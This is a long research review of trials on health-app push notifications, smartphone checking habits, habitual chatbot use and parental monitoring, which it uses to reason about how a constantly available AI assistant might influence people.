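A much larger trial, myBPmyLife, found that notifications had no effect on walking. It gave 602 adults with high blood pressure a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor, and a randomly chosen half also got an app and notifications. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the notifications that 287 of these people received over six months. At four decision points a day, each person had a 25% chance of getting a message, which was equally likely to encourage physical activity or less salty food. The analysis covered 187,517 decision points, and each person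 got about one message a day.

People took 1.01 times as many steps in the hour after an activity message as they did after no message (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04). The trial therefore ruled out all but a small benefit, since a 4% increase would be roughly 18 steps on the average of 456 an hour. People who were less active to begin with took about 4% more steps after a message, but this result came from an exploratory analysis. Messages about food did not increase the number of lower-salt choices people recorded over the next 24 hours (ratio 0.93, interval 0.83 to 1.04).

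The food messages did bring people back to the app. In the hour after one, people were 95.5% more likely to use it, and their searches for low-salt foods rose by 113%. Both effects were largest at the beginning and shrank over the six months without disappearing. Golbus and colleagues decided to look at app use only after the trial, which usually calls for caution, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance. The messages encouraged people to look up alternatives to salty foods in the app, so people were following the part of the advice that took a few seconds. They may also have eaten less salt without recording it.

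Together, the app and messages did seem to change people's behavior. At six months, people who had them walked 489 more steps a day (with a wide interval, 22 to 956) and consumed 285 mg less sodium than people who had only the watch and the monitor. The immediate effect of the messages explains hardly any of the extra walking, because activity messages arrived about once every two days and, even at 18 steps each, would have added about 9 steps a day. The rest must have come from the app's goals and feedback, from slower effects of the messages, or from both. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the messages may have helped by bringing people back to the app. If so, most of the advisor's influence came from what people did after they returned. Blood pressure, which the program was meant to lower, did not fall further than in the comparison group.

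A second test of whether prompts bring people back used Drink Less, a British app for cutting down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomized what 349 new users received at 8 p.m. each day for 30 days. The standard message asked users to complete their mood and drinks diary. The researchers also wrote 30 new messages explaining how parts of the app could help.

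| Message at 8 p.m. | Opened the app within an hour | Opened the app within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| Standard reminder | 13.1% | 34.2% |
| One of the new messages | 12.2% | 35.1% |

After adjusting for differences such as age and recent use, Bell and colleagues found that a message made people about 3.5 times as likely to open the app within an hour, but only 1.3 times as likely within 24 hours. For every 100 messages, about nine extra people opened the app in the first hour, but the difference fell to about seven over 24 hours. Perhaps a quarter of the extra visits would have happened later anyway. Messages that gave a reason to open the app worked no better than plain reminders, which suggests that people responded more to the notification than to the reason it gave.

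Bell and colleagues did not detect any decline over the 30 days, but the trial was too small to rule one out. They had planned for 1,200 users. Their best estimate was that the effect shrank by 0.7% a day, but the data also fit a daily loss of 2.5%, which would halve the effect in a month. The trial also cannot show whether anyone drank less, because users so often skipped diary entries or filled them in days later that the researchers considered the diaries unusable for this purpose.

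Prompts don't always bring many people back to an app. Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018), in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, studied 1,255 users of JOOL, a workplace well-being app, over 89 days. A tailored health message made people only 3.9% more likely to rate measures such as their energy and sleep in the app within 24 hours. One more notification is easy to overlook, since smartphone users get about 50 a day, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

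These four trials suggest that prompts bring people back to an advisor more reliably than they change what people do. But only myBPmyLife offers a usable comparison of the two effects, and HeartSteps did get people walking for a while. The difference may reflect effort, since tapping a notification takes a second and a walk takes several minutes. If so, prompts might work just as well for any quick action, even one outside the app, such as drinking a glass of water. A trial could test this by randomizing whether prompts ask for a quick or slow action, and whether people do it inside or outside the app.

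If the pattern holds, looking only at what people do right after a prompt will underestimate a proactive assistant's total influence, because each return visit is another chance to give advice.

### How many messages, and when

Pop-Eleches, Thirumurthy and colleagues (2011) randomized how often patients taking HIV drugs at a rural clinic in Kenya received text message reminders. Some got them daily and others weekly, as described in *Mobile Phone Technologies Improve Adherence to Antiretroviral Treatment in a Resource-Limited Setting*. *Text Messaging for Improving ART Adherence No Effects After 1 Year* reports that weekly messages made patients 13 percentage points more likely to take at least 90% of their doses over 48 weeks. Weekly messages also reduced interruptions in treatment, according to aidsmap's *Weekly text messages improve HIV drug adherence in Kenya*. J-PAL's *Text Messages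 as Reminders for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in Kenya* reports that daily messages did not change how often patients skipped doses.

In the earlier arithmetic, a daily advisor lost its lead over an occasional one only if each message became much weaker. In Kenya, daily messages apparently achieved less than weekly ones. Habituation is a natural explanation, although a daily reminder of having HIV might also be unpleasant, or risky if someone else reads the phone. Weekly messages may not help everywhere. A 2012 trial in Cameroon found no improvement in adherence, and the later trial reported in *Text Messaging for Improving ART Adherence* found no effect after a year.

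Other studies show no advantage for infrequent messages. *Promoting Engagement With a Digital Health Intervention (HeLP-Diabetes)* cites research in which daily texts had a larger effect on health behavior than less frequent texts. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media*, a review of prompts sent anywhere from several times a day to once a year, found successes at both high and low frequencies. Ten programs with monthly prompts had significant results and three did not. Such comparisons are weak because the programs differed in many ways besides frequency. Smoking-cessation programs, for instance, often sent the most messages around the quit date, when people presumably needed them most.

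In *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications*, Morrison, Musolesi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 77 people using Healthy Mind, a stress-management app, to receive notifications daily, occasionally, or at times chosen using the phone's sensors. The daily and sensor-timed groups viewed and acted on more notifications than the occasional group. All three groups viewed about the same share of their notifications, so there was no sign that rarer messages got more attention. Overall use of the app did not differ meaningfully either. Sensor timing had no clear advantage over a daily schedule, unlike the well-timed offers of help in Liu and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment, but the trial was small and exploratory.

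Need may matter more than frequency. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that followed 1,565 doctors through the first six months of their internship. Depression becomes several times more common during the internship year than in the general population. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned every intern to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to receive none. In weeks with notifications, one arrived about every other day.

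After a week of low mood, notifications improved interns' mood compared with a week of silence. After a week of high mood, the estimated effect was negative. The same pattern appeared with activity messages and steps, and with sleep messages and hours of sleep. The wording may be one reason. One message said that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5% after the internship begins, which might comfort someone who has had a bad week and discourage someone who has had a good one. NeCamp and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but their results favor selective advising, in which the advisor speaks only when things are going badly. A fixed schedule averages the helpful weeks with the harmful ones, which could make the same messages look useless.

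### When encouragement becomes repetitive

Personalized encouragement can also become tiresome, but its effects may remain. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used AI to put people's faces on videos of fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). For four weeks, some participants watched these videos of their "ideal selves" before exercising each day, while others exercised without them. In an earlier one-week experiment, the researchers had also tried motivational messages in a clone of each person's voice, but these had no reliable effect, and some participants found them funny or distracting.

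People who watched the videos improved faster at first, but after about two weeks the two groups were improving at similar rates. In the final week, the video group's improvement since the first day was larger than the other group's by 31 percentage points for wall-sits and 28 for crunches, compared with about 18 and 15 in the first week. This lead was statistically significant, but its growth since the first week was not. The video group's interest in the exercises peaked after five to seven days and then fell towards the other group's level, and one man said the repetitive videos had made him lose interest.

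He and colleagues argue that people had come to treat the fitter version of themselves as their standard, so they no longer needed the video. But exercise also makes people stronger, so someone who did more crunches in the first two weeks could do more in the fourth with or without encouragement. The study can't separate these explanations. Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end, and 18 of the original 31 had already taken part in the one-week experiment.

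The results show that the effect of advice can wear off in two ways. In HeartSteps, the response to each new suggestion faded, while in He and colleagues' study, the extra improvement faded but the accumulated gain did not. An advisor whose daily messages no longer have a visible effect may still have changed what a person does, if the early messages started something that sustains itself, such as getting fitter.

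### Constant measurement

Wearable sensors can monitor a person all day, so they are a good way to test whether continuous monitoring has an influence of its own. The best-known trial, IDEA, began in 2010 at the University of Pittsburgh and tested whether adding a wearable device to a weight-loss program would help people lose more weight over the long term. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016), 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 went on a low-calorie diet, were told to exercise more and attended group counseling.

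Participants given the device lost less weight over two years than those without it, although both groups improved their diet, fitness and activity, according to NHLBI's *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*. The reason is unclear because the groups did not differ significantly in diet, physical activity or fitness, as Fisher and Milligan (2016) point out in *Wearable technology does not improve weight loss when added to behavioral intervention*. People may have relied on the device instead of watching what they ate, or rewarded themselves with food for the exercise it recorded, but the trial found no significant difference in diet, so it does not directly support either explanation. John Jakicic, who led the trial, told McGraw in *Study: Fitness Trackers Don't Aid Weight Loss* that "The device will not do it on its own," so doctors who recommend a tracker need to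 help patients use the information.

IDEA tested technology from the early 2010s, and it compared a program with and without a device, rather than constant and occasional feedback. But later research on blood pressure has had similar results. Golbus and colleagues describe BP Home, a trial in which more than 2,000 patients measured their blood pressure with either a standard monitor or one connected to a smartphone app. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by more than 10 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Golbus and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 7,000 patients from 15 studies, in which measuring one's own blood pressure had no effect by itself after a year but helped when combined with more intensive support, such as lifestyle counseling or systematic adjustment of medication.

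These findings suggest that measurement is useful mainly when someone acts on the results. *Short message service (SMS) reminders and real-time adherence monitoring* describes a pilot trial in rural Uganda where researchers did so. In the trial, 63 people starting HIV treatment received devices that tracked in real time whether they were taking their medication. The researchers tried daily and weekly reminders, as well as messages sent only after a late or missed dose. If the lapses continued, they also tried alerting a friend or relative the patient had chosen. They concluded that reminders combined with monitoring improved adherence.

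### A coach that is always there

A coaching app combines constant availability with prompts and, often, monitoring. Golbus and colleagues describe a 2020 trial in which some people with uncontrolled blood pressure got an AI coach, a smartphone app that talked with them about measuring their blood pressure, managing their condition and living more healthily. Others got an ordinary tracking app. Both groups had a home blood pressure monitor. After six months, the change in blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the coach were more confident that they could control their blood pressure, and they tended to report more physical activity.

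As in the experiment on charitable donations, the AI in this trial affected how people felt but didn't detectably change the outcome that mattered. It was far less capable than current models, though, and one that converses better might have a larger effect. The trial also compared the AI with a tracking app, so it doesn't show how an AI coach would compare with a human coach who has scheduled appointments.

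The more intensive programs in the 15 pooled studies included changes to medication, which a doctor can make and a coaching app ordinarily can't. If those changes account for much of the programs' success, making an app available for more hours won't make up for its inability to prescribe. But the programs combined several kinds of support, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from medication and how much from the relationship with a person.

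Another problem is that people stop using a coach that is always available. By day 23, 68% of Drink Less users had gone at least a week without opening the app. Such a gap typically began after 11 days for users who received daily notifications and after seven for those who received none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group without notifications had only 97 people instead of the planned 400. Even in myBPmyLife, which paid participants up to $100, a quarter were in the program for 25 days or less.

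Departures like these can distort estimates of how well a coach works. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response may be a sign of disengagement and shouldn't be treated as neutral. Suppose 100 people start with a coach and 30 remain after a month, each walking 500 more steps a day than before. The coach's effect on users who stayed is 500 steps a day, but if the other 70 have gone back to their old habits, its average effect on everyone who started is 150.

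HeartSteps, myBPmyLife and Drink Less all measured the effects of messages while people were still receiving them, so they can't show whether people would keep walking or recording their drinks after the messages stopped for good. In He and colleagues' study, the gains lasted after participants had grown bored with the videos, but participants were still watching them every day.

### Goals that people had already chosen

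Most people in these trials already wanted to do what the messages recommended. Drink Less enrolled only people who said they were interested in drinking less, and the HIV patients in Kenya were already taking the drugs. For them, a message to fill in a drinks diary or take a pill is a reminder of a decision they have made. Telling a contented drinker to cut down is normative guidance, because the drinker would have to accept a new goal.

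This difference makes the weak effects on conduct more striking. If a prompt can't get people who have joined a walking program to walk more, it is presumably even less likely to work on people who see no reason to walk. Volunteers are also less likely than others to feel pressured. HeartSteps users could turn suggestions off for up to eight hours, and anyone who disliked a phone commenting on their habits could stay out of the trial. Reactance to unrequested moral advice could therefore be much stronger than these trials recorded.

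In another respect, normative guidance may influence people more easily than prompts to walk, because someone can change their mind about whether to forgive a brother without the time and effort that walking takes. The obstacle in myBPmyLife may have been what Golbus and colleagues call "behavioral inertia", which would affect beliefs less than habits. The trials of political persuasion found that one conversation could change opinions considerably, at least for a while. Small effects on steps are therefore weak evidence that an assistant's frequent remarks would not change its users' values.

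An advisor can also replace a person's chosen goal with its own. *The Impact of Intervention Design on User Engagement in Digital Therapeutics Research* describes an app that sent extra notifications to people who hadn't finished their tasks. One said that "Malang is waiting" and asked whether the user had finished the class yet. Another acknowledged that the reminders were annoying but said that continued use could reduce the person's symptoms. The user signed up to feel better, but the first message presents finishing the class as an obligation to Malang.

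The third and newest version of HeartSteps goes further towards changing what people want. The second version used a learning algorithm to choose when to suggest a walk, aiming to increase steps over the next half-hour. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that whether people stay active depends more on how they feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. The third version will therefore try to improve those feelings by pairing suggestions to walk with something pleasant. People who want to exercise more have asked for this help, but the same method could make someone come to like a goal they had never chosen. Because it gives no orders, it might provoke little reactance.

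## How constant access turns checking a phone into a habit

The notifications in the health trials brought people back to an app, usually for a short while. A habit can bring them back without a notification, so constant access might lead people to consult an advisor without really deciding to.

According to *What is habit and how can it be used* (2024), a behavior becomes habitual when a person links it to a cue so firmly that the cue triggers it automatically. Psychologists use "habit" in this sense, which is narrower than doing something often. *The habitual characteristic of smart phone use under relevant cues* lists external cues, such as places and sounds, and internal ones, such as moods and urges.

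Suppose a woman who is bored waiting for a bus takes out her phone, finds a message from a friend within three seconds and feels less bored. The first few times, she decides to look. After enough repetitions, just arriving at the bus stop makes her reach for the phone, even on days when nobody has written. Phones suit this process because they are nearly always within reach, so the cue, the action and the reward can follow one another within seconds. By contrast, a man who looks up train times forty times a month because he takes forty trains does it often, but not necessarily out of habit.

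### Thirty seconds at a time

Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues (2011), in *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive*, defined a checking habit as a brief, repeated look at changing content that a device can show quickly. They compared usage logs from 136 smartphone users in 2009 and 160 laptop users in 2007, all in the United States.

The researchers couldn't tell from logs whether someone had decided to look, so they counted sessions that seemed likely to be habitual. These lasted less than about 30 seconds, began at least ten minutes after the previous session, and were spent mostly on rewarding apps such as messaging or a web browser. Smartphone users averaged 3.4 such sessions a day and laptop users 0.4. Smartphone users also had more sessions overall (a median of 34 a day, compared with 7), but a larger share of their sessions seemed habitual, roughly 9% compared with 3%.

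The researchers also reanalyzed a field experiment from 2004 and 2005 with an early Nokia smartphone. After a period of normal use, the phone's contact book began to show live information about the user's friends or family, such as which district they were in and whether they had recently used their phones. The contact book was no faster to open, but people went from taking a quick look at it 0.1 times a day to 0.9. They also went from briefly waking the phone 5.4 times a day to 12.1, and from using other applications 9.7 times a day to 16.0. Oulasvirta and colleagues suggest that checking can be a "gateway" to other uses of a phone.

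This before-and-after comparison covers only a family of four and a group of five entrepreneurs, with no control group that kept the ordinary contact book throughout. People also had good reason to look more often because there was more to see. The experiment therefore suggests that rewarding content increases checking, but not that the checking had become automatic.

If new content draws people back, a proactive assistant may create a checking habit more easily than a chatbot that only answers. The chatbot has nothing new to show until its user types something, while the proactive assistant may have added a suggestion overnight.

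In a third study, 12 students in Helsinki kept diaries of their first two weeks with a new smartphone. Nine of them had at least one potential habit, which the researchers defined as using an application ten or more times in that period. A habit typically occurred in one or two situations, such as lectures or bus rides. Some students found the repeated checking annoying, and two used the word "addiction", one of them as a joke, but most didn't see it as a problem. Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people experience such habits more as an annoyance than an addiction, though they acknowledge that a study this small and short could have missed addictions.

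Counting short checks may also be a poor way to measure habit. *Zooming in on Smartphone Habits* combined phone logs from 889 German internet users with questions about how automatic their phone use felt at the time. Longer use felt more automatic. Frequency of use was less consistently related to that feeling, and brief glances had no clear relationship with it. Perhaps many glances are deliberate, such as those to see the time. But people may also fail to notice their most automatic glances, so asking them could miss the strongest habits.

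### Separating habit from weak self-control

Economists use "habit" more broadly, to mean that doing something now makes a person more likely to do it later, and doing it once can be enough. *How Do Habits Form?* reports a three-year experiment with 4,799 university employees, in which completing a first health screening raised later screening rates by 32 to 36 percentage points. A second screening had no detectable further effect. People don't usually book medical appointments automatically, so the first visit may have just shown them that screening was easy.

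A habit in this sense isn't necessarily a problem. A man who watches an hour of videos every evening, and would choose to do so if asked that morning, has a habit but no difficulty with self-control. If he had planned to watch for only ten minutes, he has a self-control problem as well. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as the combination of habit and self-control problems, and reports an experiment designed to measure each separately.

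They represent habit as a stock that past use builds up and time wears down:

next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and a larger stock makes further use more appealing. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone has long used social media for 100 minutes a day, which keeps the stock at 100. If they cut down to 40 minutes for one period, the stock falls to 70. Even if they then went back to 100 minutes, the stock would recover only to 85 in the next period and 92.5 in the one after. The effect of a temporary cut should therefore outlast the cut and gradually fade.

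In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" in their results includes a good deal of ordinary browsing. They randomly selected some participants to receive $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate random draw, they selected who could set daily time limits on their own apps.

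| Treatment | Period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary payment | Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Temporary payment | Next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Temporary payment | Three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Optional limits | Twelve weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

People had no financial reason to keep using their phones less once the payments stopped, so any lasting reduction could be evidence of habit. Some may have deleted an app or discovered that they didn't miss it, which would fit the economists' definition of habit but not the psychologists'. The payments alone couldn't show whether people had a self-control problem, because anyone might put down a phone for money.

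The limits tested self-control because people set them in advance. Any change took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody was paid to set a limit, and a person who always stopped when they had planned to would have little use for one. Yet 78% of those offered limits set some that restricted their use, and kept them until the final weeks. On average, people valued three more weeks of access to the limit feature at $4.20.

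Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but this figure comes from their model rather than directly from the experiment. They assume that the limits removed all self-control problems, which makes the immediate effect of those problems 22 minutes a day. Because using less now weakens the habit, the model predicts that the reduction would eventually grow to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of participants' original use. If the limits removed only some of the problems, the true figure would be higher. The result also depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the participants were volunteers studied at the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

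In a June 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, the economists stand by the estimate but emphasize how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They therefore consider optional tools more suitable than uniform restrictions. They also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

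Self-set limits may work less well without the encouragement people received in the experiment, where a survey guided them through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. Phones and major platforms already have tools for setting limits, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in the settings. Allcott and colleagues suggest that companies could regularly prompt users to consider limits, or set default limits that users can change.

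In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) warn that telling people to put down their phones when they could do so unaided may cause reactance. They argue for intervening only when someone wants to stop but can't. A limit that people chose the day before may cause less reactance, because it enforces their own decision.

### Routines and interruptions

A person's daily routine can strengthen a phone habit. Researchers tracked the travel and phone use of 419 people for two weeks and asked how automatically they chose their routes and destinations. App habits were stronger in places people had chosen out of habit, according to Oregon State University's *Resolving to spend less time on your smartphone?* (2025). Social apps were less tied to particular places than other apps. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analyzed app records from 1,972 people and found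 that adolescents' use followed the school day, while other groups had weaker daily patterns.

If people form a habit of consulting an assistant in the same way, that habit may depend partly on their surroundings. Someone who asks it about the day ahead on every bus ride to work might ask less after switching to cycling, even though the assistant is just as available.

Frequent checking may also be tiring. Lassila, Aledavood and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fiddling With Your Phone and Go Offline*, followed 277 adults in Germany for seven months, recording 13.8 million views of websites and apps. They also surveyed people up to four times about information overload, the feeling of having more information than one can process. To measure how fragmented a person's use was, they calculated the inactive share of each session:

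sparseness = 1 − (active time / length of session)

A session ended only after 20 minutes without activity. Someone who reads the news for one minute, puts the phone down for five and then shops for four has been inactive for five of the ten minutes, which gives a sparseness of 0.5. Ten minutes of uninterrupted reading would give a sparseness of 0.

The most overloaded people had much more fragmented phone use (higher "sparseness") than the others. More time on a phone was weakly associated with more overload, while time on a computer had no association with it. The study can't establish that fragmented use causes overload. Lassila suggests in Aalto University's *Fragmented phone use — not total screen time — is the main driver* that the negative emotions linked to overload may also lead people to check their phones more.

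Consulting an assistant in forty short bursts might therefore tire people more than one long conversation of the same total length. That could make them less willing to weigh its advice carefully. Some might then ignore the advice, while others might accept it without much thought, so overload could either reduce or increase the assistant's influence.

### From opening an assistant to following its advice

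The phone studies show that people can come to open a device with little thought, but not that they act on what they read there. Someone may check email every ten minutes and still ignore most of the requests in it.

If habit leads someone to open an assistant twice as often, its total influence on them doubles only if they ask about a decision each time and give the advice as much weight as before. Extra visits spent looking for new messages don't add to its influence.

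Few studies measure habitual consultation of chatbots directly. The closest is an experiment with 592 participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Some participants first had to complete two short tasks with a chatbot, others completed two without one, and a comparison group filled in a questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using the chatbot. People who had already used it chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone were no less likely to use the chatbot than the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from having used it earlier.

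In a separate experiment, easy tasks took 70 seconds on average with the chatbot and 60 without it. Across easy and harder tasks, people expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds, but it saved only about 7.5.

People also used the chatbot more than expected. One group said they would want AI help with 33% of tasks, but another group used it for 47% when doing them. For five of the tasks, only about 2% of the first group on average expected to want help, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it. One of these five was a moral question about whether to divert a runaway trolley to save five people. However, the chatbot was just below the answer box, and people taking a paid online survey may have had little reason to think hard about the trolley question.

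These results are consistent with the start of a habit, but each experiment lasted only one session. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have kept using the method they had just used. The researchers also counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used the chatbot, even though some people only wanted to check an answer or see what it would write, and didn't use its response.

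Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured both how often people asked for advice and how closely they followed it. In early 2024, 200 people wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip, and could click a button to see advice from an AI. They asked for it 81% of the time. People who used AI often in daily life were not significantly more likely to ask (a correlation of 0.06), but when they did see the advice, their plans resembled it slightly more than other people's did (a correlation of 0.16).

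If daily use created a general habit of asking, frequent users should have asked more. But most people clicked the button, which left little room for a difference, and some had never thought of using AI to plan events. The link between daily use and following advice is also weak, and it may only mean that people who trust AI both use it more and copy it more.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots said they used them often and for almost any purpose, whether or not it was appropriate. The phone habits in the Helsinki diaries, by contrast, were tied to one or two situations. The cue for chatbot use may be internal, such as a moment of uncertainty, which can occur anywhere. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries about addictive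 use and linked dependence to getting exactly what one wants with minimal effort. People who write about their addiction online are unlikely to be typical users, and neither study measured whether users followed the chatbot's advice.

Records of ordinary use could show how often people return, but not whether a visit was automatic or what the person did afterwards. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), for example, used browsing data from 45,386 households, of which 9,481 visited ChatGPT.

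A habit of asking could still change how much weight people give to advice, by changing when they ask. In experiments like Yaniv's, people commit to their own answer before they see the advisor's, and then tend to stay close to it. Someone who turns to an assistant at the first sign of uncertainty may not have formed an answer of their own. Colombatto and colleagues' participants could request advice before writing anything, and 53% of the plans they wrote after requesting it were more than 80% similar to the AI's text by a standard measure. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from the advice. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had requested advice and 30% of the plans by people who had not.

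## What studies of parental monitoring show

Parents come closer than any other human advisors to being always available. They live with their children for years and often tell them, unasked, how to behave. Psychologists use the term parental monitoring for whatever parents do to find out where their children are, who they are with and what they are doing. Parents do this largely so that they can step in if their children misbehave, though monitoring is not itself advice. Most of the research concerns adolescents, who spend more and more time out of their parents' sight.

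### What parents know and how they know it

From the 1960s to the 1990s, public service announcements in the United States asked parents, "It's 10 o'clock – do you know where your children are?" Smetana, Campione-Barr and Tilton-Weaver (2024), in *Parenting*, trace the announcements to research that presented monitoring as the main way to curb adolescents' problem behavior. Dishion, a psychologist who promoted this view, considered adequate monitoring necessary but not sufficient for effective parenting. A mother whose son spends his evenings with boys who steal can punish him or keep him away from them only if she finds out.

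But most of the studies behind this view measured parents' knowledge rather than their monitoring. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that researchers typically asked adolescents how much their parents "REALLY know" about their activities. A father may know where his daughter is because he monitors her, by asking her or by having a rule that she must tell him, but he may also know because she likes to talk about her plans over dinner.

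Stattin and Kerr separated these possibilities in *Parental Monitoring* (2000), a study of 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured what parents knew and three ways they might have learned it: the child told them things (disclosure), they asked (solicitation), or they had rules requiring the child to keep them informed (control). Later researchers have reused the questions. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, for example, measured solicitation by asking how often parents wanted to know what had happened in the child's free time.

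Parents' knowledge of their children's activities came mainly from what the children freely told them. This disclosure was also more closely linked than parents' questions or control to how often the children broke rules or got into trouble with the police. Both results held for boys and girls, and for parents' and children's answers. Stattin and Kerr concluded that surveillance was not the best advice to give parents, and that parents needed to know what makes children willing to talk.

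Researchers later found a similar pattern in the United States, Chile and the Philippines, where parents who tried to monitor their children did not always learn much. But the Swedish measure of disclosure had problems. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of its questions concerned willingness to tell, so some of the "disclosure" may have come after a parent insisted. The measure also included keeping secrets, so part of the link between low disclosure and delinquency may exist because delinquents have more to hide.

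Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006) argue in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* that parents may affect how much their children disclose, so the result does not mean that parents have little influence. In interviews that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, American adolescents said they told their parents things that they considered the parents' business or wanted help with. They said they held back to avoid unwanted control, or when they saw no need to say more.

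### Monitoring that yields no information

Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge*, accept that parents learn most of what they know from what their children tell them. But they dispute the conclusion, which many researchers take for granted, that monitoring can affect children only by giving parents information. Suppose a mother turns on location sharing on her son's phone and never opens the app. She learns nothing, but he may stay away from certain places because she could look.

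Aks and colleagues describe several other ways monitoring might work. It may create a "parental presence" in the child's mind, so that the child remembers the parents' rules when the parents are elsewhere. Parents who try to meet the parents of their child's friends convey something to the child even if they fail. Wrong information can also have an effect, since parents who mistakenly suspect their daughter of drinking may make rules that keep her from starting. Monitoring may also let parents catch and punish a particular offense. This involves learning something, but they distinguish it from general knowledge of the child's life.

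To find out how much of the effect depends on knowledge, they looked for studies that had measured monitoring, knowledge and behavior separately, and found three. The best of them, by Lippold and colleagues, followed 780 children from rural American communities. It measured monitoring in the fall of sixth grade, parents' knowledge the following spring, and the children's behavior two years after that. The calculation uses three numbers: *a*, the link between monitoring and knowledge; *b*, the link between knowledge and behavior; and *c*, the link between monitoring and behavior that remains after accounting for knowledge.

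share through knowledge = (a × b) / (a × b + c)

For substance use, *a* was 0.29, *b* was −0.12 and *c* was −0.20, so knowledge accounted for about −0.035 of a total effect of −0.235, or 15%. For delinquency, it accounted for 34%. Aks and colleagues report that knowledge accounted for 6% to 34% of the effect across the three studies, and infer that the rest came about in other ways.

That inference is too strong. The range comes from only five of the 16 tests in the three studies. In some of the others, the two parts had opposite signs, so a percentage would have made no sense. In one study of nearly 4,000 American high school students, those whose parents monitored them more used slightly more drugs or alcohol than those whose parents knew just as much but monitored less (a coefficient of 0.14). Monitoring might have provoked the students to use more, or their parents might have asked more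 questions because they suspected something. Where monitoring still appears protective after accounting for what parents knew, the link may reflect other differences between families, or a questionnaire that captured only part of that knowledge.

Still, a child who behaves differently because a parent might look is responding to an advisor who hasn't said anything yet. Similarly, Noti and Chen's participants imitated an algorithm before seeing its advice.

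### Tracking without conversation

When Stattin and Kerr did their study, parents usually had to ask someone where their child was, but many can now check a phone. For *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents in 2024. The adolescents were 11 to 18 years old, and 14 on average. Parents reported how often they used digital tools to check their child's grades or homework, location and bank account.

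| How often parents checked | School | Location | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.6% | 34.3% | 9.9% |
| A few times a year | 15.6% | 20.8% | 33.5% |
| A few times a month | 32.8% | 15.8% | 43.4% |
| A few times a week | 41.7% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| A few times a day | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

All but two of the parents tracked something, although for some this meant looking at a bank balance twice a year. Constant checking was rare, and even for schoolwork only about one parent in 16 looked several times a day. Like chatbot users, parents often don't use a source of information that is always available.

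Most adolescents accepted their parents tracking their schoolwork and money. About a quarter said location tracking was "not okay", but fewer than 1% rejected all three kinds of tracking. Adolescents were also more accepting of location and money tracking than those in 175 pairs surveyed in 2019, even though location tracking had become more frequent. Boele and colleagues suggest that young people who grow up with constant connection may come to see tracking as normal. If so, how people first react to being watched by an assistant may not reliably predict how they will react five years later.

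Parents who tracked more also tended to be more overprotective, though the links were weak, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.18 when parents rated themselves. Adolescents whose parents often checked their schoolwork or money also rated those parents as more overprotective, but location tracking had no significant link with the adolescents' ratings. Frequent trackers were somewhat more likely to see the world as dangerous and to find uncertainty hard to bear, but they were not more anxious in general. Tracking might reassure such parents or give them more to worry about, and a single survey can't show which.

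Boele and colleagues had expected that adolescents whose parents tracked them more would feel less free, more anxious and more depressed. They found no reliable link between tracking and any of these. But the survey didn't cover tracking of what adolescents do on their phones, which they may consider more private than their grades.

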